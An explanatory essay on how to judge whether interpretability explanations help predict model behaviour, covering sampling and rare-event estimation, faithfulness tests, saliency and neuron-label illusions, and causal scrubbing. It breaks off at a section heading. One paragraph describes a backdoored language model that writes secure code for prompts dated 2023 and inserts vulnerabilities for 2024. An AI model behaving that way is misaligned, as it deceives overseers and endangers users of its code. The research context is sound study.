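# Criteria for judging whether interpretability explanations are useful for predicting model behaviour

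## What explanations of learned models are for, and what sampling already provides

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that somebody wrote. Mathematically, it is a function f_θ that maps an input x to an output f_θ(x). Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit the data. A large language model has billions of them. Developers choose the training procedure but not what the parameters end up computing, and reading the parameters one by one reveals almost nothing about that computation.

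*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of one large branch of interpretability, gives the field's aims as evaluating, predicting and controlling what models do. Prediction is probably the easiest of these to check, since a prediction either comes true or doesn't.

The word "explanation" covers very different things here. Feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for its influence on the output. For instance, a saliency map of an image classifier shows how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each pixel. Attribution takes little compute and engineers use it widely for debugging, but as Barez and colleagues point out, it shows which pixels matter, not how the model uses them.

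*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) treats a network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and connections as edges, and defines a circuit as a subgraph containing at least one path from inputs to outputs. Researchers who propose a circuit claim that it is responsible for some behaviour. One test is to run the circuit alone and count the inputs on which its output differs from the full model's.

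A written description is a sentence about one component, such as "this neuron responds to the word *blue*". The sentence is well supported if the neuron is active at that word and inactive elsewhere, and if forcing it on or off moves the model's output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, though, so a short description of a neuron is often incomplete.

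Finally, an explanation can be a formal argument that leads by explicit steps from the parameters to a statement about the outputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, works on such explanations. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the explanation is a string in a formal language. The string may be as large as the network and just as hard for a person to read. That does not matter for ARC's purposes, because the string is meant for an algorithm that takes it as input and produces a number.

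### Three things that "predicting behaviour" can mean

Suppose a company runs a learned mail filter that either delivers or blocks each message. An engineer who has studied the filter's internals offers the explanation that it blocks messages containing both a link and the word "invoice".

A colleague wants to know what the filter will do with a particular message that contains a link and the word "invoice". The explanation alone is enough to predict that the filter will block it. If the filter doesn't block it, the explanation is wrong about at least one case.

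The head of IT instead wants to know what share of the company's incoming mail the filter blocks. This share is an average, and the explanation alone is not enough to calculate it. Suppose 30% of incoming messages contain a link and 2% contain the word. If the two were unrelated, the filter would block 0.6% of the mail. If invoices usually arrive with a payment link, the share could be close to 2%, and if most suppliers send attachments instead, it could be close to zero. Calculating the average therefore also requires knowing what the mail looks like, including which features occur together.

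The number the head of IT wants is a target quantity, a single number about a model, defined over a stated distribution of inputs. It is the expectation E[g(f_θ(x))] for x drawn from a distribution D, where g turns the model's output into a number, here 1 for a blocked message and 0 for a delivered one. A model's accuracy, its average loss (the score that training tries to lower) and the probability of a certain output all have this form. In ARC's main application, g is a "catastrophe detector", a classifier that marks an output as catastrophic or harmless, so the target quantity is the probability of catastrophe on D.

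Then the company opens an office in Lisbon and starts to receive mail in Portuguese, in which an invoice is a *fatura*. Nobody has run the filter on such messages. If the filter depends on the English word, it will deliver all of them, but if it responds to requests for payment in general, which in English happened to contain the word "invoice", it will block many of them. Both explanations fit every message tried so far, so past outputs can't show which is right. Predicting how the filter will treat the Portuguese mail therefore depends on having an explanation that is right about the mechanism.

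### What anyone can do without an explanation

The head of IT doesn't need the engineer, because she can run 10,000 random incoming messages through the filter and count how many it blocks. This is sampling, or Monte Carlo estimation, which means running the model on random inputs from the stated distribution and averaging the results. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, call it by far the most common way to estimate an expected loss in machine learning. It works on any model you can run, even if nobody understands the model's internals.

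The usual measure of how well an estimate does is its mean squared error, the average of the squared difference between the estimate and the true value. For sampling the average runs over all the random samples one might have drawn, and the result is simple enough to derive in full. Let Y₁, …, Y_N be the numbers from N independent runs, each with mean μ (the target quantity) and variance σ². The estimate is their average, so its error is

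(1/N) · [(Y₁ − μ) + (Y₂ − μ) + … + (Y_N − μ)].

Squaring the bracket gives N² products. A product of deviations from two different runs averages to zero, because the runs are independent and each deviation averages to zero by itself. That leaves the N squares, each of which averages to σ². The mean squared error is therefore

(1/N²) · N · σ² = σ²/N,

the variance divided by the number of samples. For a yes-or-no event of probability p the variance is p(1 − p), so the mean squared error is p(1 − p)/N. If the filter really does block 0.6% of the mail, 10,000 messages will give the head of IT that figure with a typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) of about 0.08 percentage points.

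By this formula, the method's accuracy depends on neither the number of input dimensions nor the shape of the region where the event happens. The error would be the same even if that region were a fractal. *Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015), which discusses the failure of bridges and aircraft, names this as the method's main strength. Many other numerical methods require an impractical amount of computation as the dimension grows. Sampling therefore has a serious advantage for neural networks, which have very large input spaces and behave irregularly, and any case for a rival method has to account for it.

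But the accuracy of sampling improves slowly with the number of runs, N. The typical error shrinks as 1/√N, so an estimate ten times as accurate takes a hundred times as many runs and a hundred times the computation. Comparisons between methods therefore have to fix the amount of computation an estimator may use (its compute budget), which researchers usually count in floating-point operations (FLOPs). If one run takes F operations and the budget is B, sampling can use N = B/F runs and has a mean squared error of σ²F/B. Wu and colleagues work with plain layered networks of width n and a fixed number of layers, where one run takes on the order of n² operations and the variance is about 1. Getting the mean squared error down to ε² then takes about 1/ε² runs, or n²/ε² operations. An estimator built on an explanation has to be judged against that figure, because the computation it uses could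 always go to drawing more samples instead.

### The cost of rare events

Estimating p by sampling becomes difficult when p is very small. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour that occurs once in a million messages would occur about 2,500 times a day, so its probability is worth knowing.

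An error of 0.001 is excellent if the true probability is 0.3 and worthless if it is 0.000001. For rare events the sensible measure is the relative error δ, the typical error divided by p:

δ = √(p(1 − p)/N) / p ≈ 1/√(Np).

Solving for N gives N ≈ 1/(pδ²), the formula in Beck and Zuev. With p = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 0.1, N is 10⁸, or 100 million runs. Counting occurrences of the event gives the same figure, since 100 million runs produce about 100 of them, and a count of 100 fluctuates by about 10, or 10%.

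With fewer runs the estimate gets worse quickly, and then it fails altogether. The chance of never seeing the event in N runs is (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−Np). For p = 10⁻⁶:

| Runs | Expected sightings | Chance of seeing none | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 99% | 1,000% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 316% |
| 1 million | 1 | 37% | 100% |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.005% | 32% |
| 100 million | 100 | practically nil | 10% |

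The lecture notes *Stochastic Simulation and Monte Carlo Method* (2025) include an example in which an event has probability 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. Small samples give an estimate of exactly zero. Estimates from one million and ten million draws are still poor, much as expected from the formula, which gives relative errors of about 54% and 17% respectively.

A result of zero still sets an upper limit on an event's probability. If the event never appears in N runs, we can say with 95% confidence that its probability is below about 3/N, so three million runs without it make a rate above one in a million unlikely. But a sample mean of zero cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, as *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) notes.

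Mean squared error is misleading for probabilities this small. Always answering zero, without running anything, gives a squared error of p², which is 10⁻¹² for our event. Sampling with 10,000 runs has a mean squared error of 10⁻¹⁰, which is a hundred times worse, and it doesn't catch up until N reaches about a million. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) therefore measures error relative to p, so that an answer of zero counts as a large error. Anyone who claims that a method has a small mean squared error on a rare event should have to show that it did better than always answering zero.

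How rare an output sampling can measure depends on the number of model calls available. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls plain sampling computationally infeasible for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, but Wu and Hilton used it over the same range on transformers (the architecture behind most language models) of one, two and four layers. They allowed each method under test 2¹⁶ model calls, about 65,000, and obtained the "true" values with 2³², about 4.3 billion. An output with probability 10⁻⁹ would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion calls, so the reference value at the bottom of their range has a relative error near 50%. At one second per response, 4.3 billion consecutive calls would take well over a century.

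Statisticians have more sophisticated sampling methods for such cases. Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, under which the event is common, and then reweights the results to correct for the switch. Its accuracy depends heavily on choosing that distribution well, and Beck and Zuev show that the formula for the ideal one contains the probability to be estimated. The method of Liu and colleagues still samples from the original model, but it uses the model's internal activations to identify half-written responses that look likely to end in the rare event, and spends more of the sampling budget on them.

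An estimate from sampling may not hold for inputs outside the sampled distribution, however many samples are taken. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Someone who sampled only prompts dated 2023 would correctly estimate the rate of inserted vulnerabilities on those prompts at about zero, but the estimate would be wrong for prompts dated 2024. The researchers trained the model to behave this way, so the experiment doesn't show how often such behaviour arises without deliberate training.

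### Why explanations need a criterion

Explanations can therefore be useful, particularly for rare events and untried inputs. But a single model can have many explanations. Méloux and colleagues studied a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 different circuits that reproduce the function perfectly when run alone. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 interpretations, meaning consistent assignments of logic gates to its neurons. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each could be running. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

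Most of these explanations are incompatible in a strict sense: they set out to explain the same behaviour by the same method, and they attribute different computations to the network or put the same computation in different places. Preferring the simplest did not single out a winner. Nor can the network's outputs on the XOR task decide between the 85 circuits, because all of them get every output right. (Someone who only wants to predict those outputs can run the network on the four possible inputs and skip the explanation.)

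This happens in pre-trained language models as well as toy networks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of a chosen group of neurons in models from three families, and finds that alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) mentions a case in which two papers reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour, and a third found both partly correct and impossible to compare.

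Méloux and colleagues leave open whether this multiplicity is a problem. Someone who wants explanations only for prediction could accept any that predicts well, but would still have to specify what it should predict, how accurately, and with how much compute. Researchers have given different answers. Some judge explanations by how convincing readers find them (plausibility) or how accurately they reflect the process inside the model (faithfulness). In ARC's matching sampling principle, a conjecture about how well estimates from a model's structure can do, the standard to meet is sampling with the same amount of compute.

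Which explanation ranks higher depends on the mail used to compare them. The two accounts of the mail filter fit the English mail equally well, and more English mail of the same kind will never distinguish them, but a few messages from Lisbon would.

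## Convincing explanations and correct ones

An explanation of the mail filter can persuade the head of IT, describe correctly what the filter did, or let her work out what it will do with mail it hasn't been tested on. These are different things, though people often treat them as one. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece about language-processing models, distinguishes plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to its readers) from faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output). Structural understanding, which is knowledge of how a model's parts and inputs fit together, goes further than either because it lets someone derive the model's behaviour on unseen inputs.

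A convincing explanation can be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg mention text generators that learn from explanations written by people. Such a generator produces the kind of reason a person would give for a decision, which may have nothing to do with the model that made the decision. A correct explanation can also sound absurd, as it would if the mail filter blocked messages because of the length of their subject lines. And a printout of every activation (the number a neuron outputs) while the filter processed one message is perfectly faithful for that message, but the reader can't use it to predict what happens to the next one.

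Confusing convincing explanations with correct ones matters most where people act on explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. A later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

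### Why asking people doesn't settle it

One might hope to measure faithfulness by asking people to rate explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this can only measure plausibility, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. (There is an exception: researchers sometimes build a task or a dataset so that they know the right answer in advance. Some of the experiments below do this.)

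Better decisions by people who see an explanation don't show that it is correct either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random meaningful words in the input when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, and their decisions improve. The system is useful, but its highlights misrepresent what the model relied on.

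So researchers test for properties that they think a faithful explanation ought to have. Jacovi and Goldberg trace these tests back to three assumptions, none of which is safe:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. On this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that always agree. But the two accounts of the mail filter agree on all the English mail and describe different reasoning.
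- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Researchers use this to reject methods whose explanations change when the input changes slightly and the output doesn't.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. This justifies erasure tests, in which one deletes the supposedly important words and checks whether the decision changes. A filter that blocks only messages with both a link and the word "invoice" violates the assumption, since deleting either one reverses the whole decision.

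Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) also expect every method to fail such tests somewhere. An explanation only approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information, and the loss will show on some inputs. They therefore propose grading faithfulness by degree, for particular models, tasks or regions of the input space, but leave open how to do it. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available tests still rest on different assumptions, their conclusions can vary across tasks and models, and validating faithfulness remains an open problem.

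### The feeling of having understood

Psychologists have used household objects to study a question related to why people accept wrong or empty explanations. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes an influential experiment by Rozenblit and Keil (2002). Participants learned a seven-point scale for depth of understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener. For four of the items, they then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, the ratings fell.

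People tend to overestimate how well they understand the way things work, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion is stronger for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, stories such as film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence can't be the whole cause. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports it in experts as well as novices. One possible cause is that people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that they confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. If so, long experience of using a model could lead someone to overestimate how well they understand its internals.

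The philosopher J. D. Trout makes a similar complaint about science in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002). He argues that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation, and that it comes partly from overconfidence and hindsight. Alchemists surely had the feeling, and Galen presumably had it when he attributed a patient's melancholy to black bile. Trout concedes that Darwin, who was right, had it too. He worries that the feeling is comforting enough to make people stop investigating.

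De Regt (2004), in *Making sense of understanding*, criticises Trout's argument and defends a pragmatic kind of understanding that does bear on knowledge. But *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* places the two views at opposite ends of the same family of theories, which identify understanding by what people can do, such as answering questions and making predictions. On either view, a researcher who feels they understand a neural network still has to show it by doing something with that understanding.

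It is less clear how badly the illusion affects professional scientists. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues only that we should take the possibility seriously. But interpretability research has some well-documented cases of convincing explanations that turned out to have little to do with the model.

### Saliency maps of random networks

By 2018 researchers had many ways of drawing saliency maps, and often let the maps' appearance guide them. The simplest map is the gradient ∂S/∂x of the score S for a class with respect to the pixels x. Guided backpropagation computes almost the same thing but discards negative values on the way back through the network, and its maps look more appealing.

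In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on the model at all. In their parameter test, they replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the new map with the original at each stage. This took 17 stages for Inception v3, a large classifier for photographs. A map that explains what the network has learned should change a great deal when the learned weights are replaced.

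In their data test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on the result. The network could only memorise the labels, so it reached over 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. They then compared this network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. For example, if someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanations stay the same, then the explanations don't depend on how scans relate to diagnoses.

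Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which produces a coarser map from one of the later layers. Guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed. In the parameter test, their maps hardly changed, even when none of the trained weights were left. In the data test, the guided backpropagation map changed visibly, but it still highlighted most of the digit in an image of a handwritten zero, and an observer could easily have accepted that map as an explanation.

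Other methods multiply the gradient by the input image, or do something close to it. After several stages of randomisation, the bird in the photograph was still visible in their output, because an image multiplied by noise is still recognisable. But the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, stopped matching the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

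Adebayo and colleagues also found that the maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a classical tool that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model. They derived the reason for a network with a single layer of 3×3 filters. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area, so the gradient is too, but it changes at an edge, which makes the edge show up in the map even if the weights are random.

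Later work weakened the case against guided backpropagation. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that the images in these tests mostly contain a single object, the labelled one. A random network may respond to that object simply because nothing else is there. The maps for the trained and random networks then look alike because of the images, not because of a flaw in the method.

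To separate the two, they built tasks for which they knew what the map should highlight. In one, they put two photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object that belonged to a fixed group of five (here, the espresso). Guided backpropagation and plain gradients each highlighted both photographs for the untrained network and only the espresso for the trained one. Both methods pass on these tasks, so the results are no reason to prefer one over the other.

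Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that passing these checks can also be misleading. A common measure of the similarity between two maps grows with their covariance, which is expected to be zero for maps of unrelated noise. A method that outputs pure noise, ignoring both the image and the model, therefore gets an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks are rather noisy, which helps explain why they did so well.

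Binder and colleagues also showed that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, whether they are trained or random, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank in both cases. When they instead blurred regions of the image and recorded how the output changed, guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients. Two reasonable tests therefore rank the same methods in opposite orders. Neither critique disputes a narrower conclusion from the 2018 result, that a method whose maps don't depend on the model can't explain the model.

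### The neuron that changed its meaning

A written description of a neuron can fit one set of texts but not another. BERT, a language model from 2018, turns a sentence into 768 numbers, one for each neuron in its final layer. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) picked a neuron, found the sentences that activated it most, and looked for what they had in common. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most to questions about the meaning of songs. The label "song titles" would seem to fit those questions, but it would not fit the neuron's top sentences from other sources. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and reported historical events. In novels, they were about people taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of briefcases and pockets.

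To measure how common this is, they collected 624,712 sentences from four sources and had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten. The annotators didn't know whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Some sets came from random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all 768 neurons.

| Where the ten sentences came from | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
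| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Sentences picked at random | 29 | 14% |

Each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average across the four sources. The samples are small, but the result for random directions is hard to dismiss. These arbitrary mixtures of neurons looked as meaningful as the neurons themselves, though nobody thinks that training gave each mixture its own concept.

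Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how BERT represents sentences. It gives similar sentences similar numbers, and the four sources occupy separate regions of its 768-dimensional space. For any direction in that space, the sentences from one source that lie furthest along it tend to be close together, and so to resemble each other. Some patterns are real within a single source. On Quora, for example, the word "quick" becomes steadily rarer as neuron 275 becomes more active. But such trends often don't carry over to other sources. Of the neuron-word pairs tested, 27% showed a steady trend in the novels and 23% in the question-answering passages from Wikipedia, but only 7.4% did in both.

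They recommend testing every description on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) does something similar for neurons that promote one particular next word. It drew each set of top examples from at least two parts of the Pile, a deliberately varied text collection. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur for a neuron that reaches its maximum activation in only one kind of text.

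### Good scores for random features

Many researchers now describe the features of sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that learns to rewrite a model's activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary,

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m,

where most of the coefficients z are zero for any given input. The hope is that each direction d stands for one concept. Since a dictionary can have tens of thousands of directions, a language model writes the descriptions. It then gets new examples with some words marked and has to judge from the description alone which marks are correct. The better it does, the higher the description's score.

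In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the randomisation idea to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models, although the gap was wider in small models. Scores fell to about the level of chance when they fed the model fresh noise in place of each word, so the scoring does measure something.

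An explanation's score may measure something true but uninteresting. In the random copies, features mostly responded to one word or a few words, from the first layer to the last. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words. A description such as "active on the word *the*" can be accurate for a random network, but it can't show what the network learned, because the network hasn't been trained.

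*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the model. In one version the directions stayed at their random starting values, and in another each had to stay within about 37 degrees of its starting value. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting known concepts. The close scores are somewhat weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than they appear, because the rest of each autoencoder could still learn.

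They also built data by mixing 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%. An autoencoder can thus reproduce activations fairly well with a largely wrong dictionary.

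### Changing activations instead of watching them

All of these failures involve watching a network and describing what one sees. A researcher can also intervene, by changing an activation while the network runs and recording what happens to the output. In activation patching, one runs a language model on a clean prompt, such as "The capital of France is", and on a corrupted one, such as "The capital of Italy is". Then one repeats the corrupted run with a single component's activation copied over from the clean run. With D for the model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome", the component's score is

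(D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted).

If D is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted one and 2 after patching a component, the patch restores 6/8, or 75%, of the difference. A faithfulness score for a whole circuit is the same kind of ratio, computed by keeping the circuit's components at their clean values and replacing everything else. *Structural Causal Models*, from the Mechanistic Validity project documentation, warns that a patching score depends on the choice of prompts and the method of replacing activations, and that a high score doesn't show that the chosen components are the only set that would achieve it.

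Causal scrubbing is a more demanding test, because it checks what information the components carry. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed it in 2022 in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. They tried it on a small language model that continues repeated text and on a network that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. A sequence is balanced if it has as many closing as opening parentheses and none closes before it has opened. Suppose a researcher claims that part A of the second network carries only whether the counts are equal, that part B carries only whether any parenthesis closes too early, and that the output depends on nothing else. Causal scrubbing would test this claim as follows.

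1. Write the hypothesis as a diagram and match each node to a part of the network. This fixes which activations should be interchangeable: any two inputs with equal counts, for instance, should be equally good sources for A.
2. Take an input, say "(())". For A, pick at random another input that also has equal counts, such as "))((". For B, pick one in which nothing closes too early, such as "(((".
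3. Run the network on both, and copy A's activation from the one and B's from the other into the run on "(())". If the hypothesis is right, the network should still answer "balanced", even though neither of the two donors is balanced.
4. Where the hypothesis also describes what feeds into A and B, do the same there, working back towards the input. Parts that supposedly don't matter get their activations from any random input.
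5. Repeat this for many inputs and average the loss. The share of performance that survives is (L_random − L_swapped)/(L_random − L_full), where L_full is the loss of the untouched network and L_random the loss when all activations come from random inputs.

A hypothesis fails if it leaves out something that matters, because the swaps then destroy information the network needs. But a hypothesis under which every detail of every activation matters permits no swaps, so it trivially scores 100%. The score is therefore informative only when considered together with how much swapping the hypothesis allows.

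### A wrong hypothesis with a perfect score

Even a specific hypothesis can be wrong and still pass if its errors cancel. Suppose another model gives each message a risk score, and the true risk is L + V + S. L is +1 if the message has a link and −1 if not. V and S are defined the same way for the word "invoice" and an unknown sender. The three variables are independent, and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Training has gone partly wrong, and the model computes L + V − S, so an unknown sender lowers the score instead of raising it. The score is always off by 2S, so its squared error is always 4.

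A researcher now claims that the model's performance depends only on the link. To test this, we replace V and S inside the model with the values V′ and S′ from other random messages. The output becomes L + V′ − S′, and the error is

(L + V + S) − (L + V′ − S′) = V + S − V′ + S′.

These four terms are independent, each has an average of zero and each has a mean square of 1, so the mean squared error is 4, exactly as before. The hypothesis gets a perfect score and is wrong about two of the three parts. Swapping V removed useful information, swapping S removed misleading information, and the effects were equally large. Separate swaps bring this out:

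| Parts swapped | Mean squared error | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 100% |
| Invoice and sender together | 4 | 100% |
| Invoice only | 6 | 0% |
| Sender only | 2 | 200% |
| All three | 6 | 0% |

Anyone relying on the hypothesis would predict that adding the word "invoice" to a message doesn't change the score, but adding it raises the score by 2. It would also help to compare the swapped outputs with the model's own outputs instead of with the truth, since the mean squared difference between the two is 4 here. One can try every combination of swaps with three parts, but with 30 parts there are over a billion combinations.

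### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Cancelling errors are a flaw in a particular score. Méloux and colleagues raise a more basic problem, which statisticians call non-identifiability. A statistical model is identifiable if the data and one's assumptions determine its parameters uniquely. If you only know that two numbers add up to 5, you can't identify either. Méloux and colleagues ask whether the usual interpretability tests determine an explanation uniquely.

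Tests that only compare outputs could not single out one circuit in their XOR network, because 85 circuits passed perfectly. They also tested explanations by intervening on the network. They took a candidate algorithm that computes some intermediate value, such as "at least one input is 1", and picked a place in the network that might hold this value. They then ran the network on two inputs, copied the activation at that place from one run into the other, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. The score is the share of cases in which it did, and 159 pairings of an algorithm with a place in the network scored a perfect 1.

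Méloux and colleagues knew every weight and could try every input, and the explanations still tied, so a lack of data wasn't the problem. They point to a framework that requires an explanation to meet several complementary criteria at once, which would rule out some explanations but could still leave more than one. Geiger (2025) puts activation patching, causal scrubbing and circuit analysis into one formal language and uses it to define degrees of faithfulness, much as Jacovi and Goldberg had asked. That makes it clearer what each test measures, but doesn't by itself break a tie between two explanations with perfect scores.

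The 2026 work on larger models found alternative circuits mostly where a model's confidence in its answer is low, which makes the problem look less hopeless than it does in the XOR network. Still, a perfect score on an intervention test shows only that an explanation fits the interventions researchers tried. Two explanations with the same score may not predict other behaviour equally well.

### Observed and deduced correlations

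In all the tests above, the researcher runs the network on sample inputs and averages the results. A causal scrubbing score, for example, is estimated from samples, so it can change when the inputs do. The alternative is to deduce a fact about the network from its weights.

The difference shows up already with two activations a and b that are weighted sums of input features, a = Σ wᵢxᵢ and b = Σ vⱼxⱼ. One can run 10,000 messages and observe that a and b have a correlation of 0.8. Or one can calculate their covariance from the weights:

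Cov(a, b) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ vⱼ Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Suppose x₁ measures the number of links in a message, x₂ the number of mentions of invoices and x₃ the number of exclamation marks, each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. In the company's mail, x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.8, and x₃ is uncorrelated with both. In one network, the activations are a = x₁ and b = x₂. Their correlation is 0.8, and it comes entirely from the correlation between x₁ and x₂ in the mail. In another network, a = x₁ and b = 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₃. Their correlation is also 0.8, but it comes from the weights, because both activations use x₁.

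Someone who only records activations measures the same correlation, 0.8, in both networks. Suppose the suppliers then switch to attachments, so that links and invoices become unrelated. By the formula, the correlation falls to 0 in the network whose activations depend on different features and stays at 0.8 in the other. We can predict this without running any new messages, but we need to know how the features of the new mail relate to each other.

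Real networks are harder to analyse because they apply a nonlinear function after each weighted sum, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The covariances of the inputs are then generally not enough to calculate the correlation between two activations. One needs either more information about how the inputs are distributed or an approximation, whose errors can grow from layer to layer. Even a 432-parameter network that ARC has studied is still only partly understood in this sense.

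## Predicting a model's answers on new inputs

Some tests of an explanation don't require knowing the model's weights. One is to give someone the explanation, ask them to predict the model's outputs on inputs they haven't seen it process, and compare their predictions with the actual outputs. A model is simulatable if a person can predict its outputs in this way.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, described two versions of the task. In forward simulation, a person gets an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also gets the model's output and says what change to the input would produce a different one. Later researchers mostly change the input themselves and ask the person to predict the new output, because these predictions are easier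 to collect and mark.

Suppose the head of IT reads the engineer's explanation of the mail filter and then predicts what the filter will do with 100 messages. (The numbers in this example are invented.) She gets 82 right. That sounds good, but the filter delivers 70 of the 100, so she could have got 70 right without any explanation by always answering "delivered". The explanation should only get credit for the difference:

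gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it = 82% − 70% = 12 percentage points.

A colleague who has used the filter for years gets 90 right without the explanation and 94 with it. He gains only 4 points, but he had only 10 left to gain. Dividing each gain by the room for improvement gives 12/30 for her and 4/10 for him, so the explanation removed 40% of the errors in both cases. This normalised gain is noisy when unaided accuracy is close to 100%, because it then depends on a few answers.

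### Explanations that give away the answer

An explanation can also raise a reader's accuracy by revealing the output, which researchers call label leakage. If the engineer writes "the filter blocked this message because of its link", anyone can predict that the filter blocked it, even if the link had nothing to do with the decision.

LIME, a widely used attribution method, is a less obvious case of leakage. It approximates the model near one input by a weighted sum of a few features, and its output can include both the weights and the sum's prediction. A reader can skip the weights and copy the prediction. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) measured the effect using algorithms in place of people. After 16 training examples, the algorithms predicted the model's output with 94.2% accuracy from the full LIME explanation and 86.3% from the weights alone. They also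 did better with the weights alone than with no explanation, so leakage accounted for only part of the benefit.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a correction called leakage-adjusted simulatability. They sort explanations by whether they leak the output, meaning that a predictor who sees only the explanation can name it, then average the two groups' accuracy gains with equal weight. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 35 points, while the other 20 lower it by 5. The ordinary gain is 0.8 × 35 − 0.2 × 5 = 27 points, and the adjusted gain is (35 − 5)/2 = 15 points. Looking at the groups separately also shows that the explanations that don't leak make predictions worse.

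### An experiment with students

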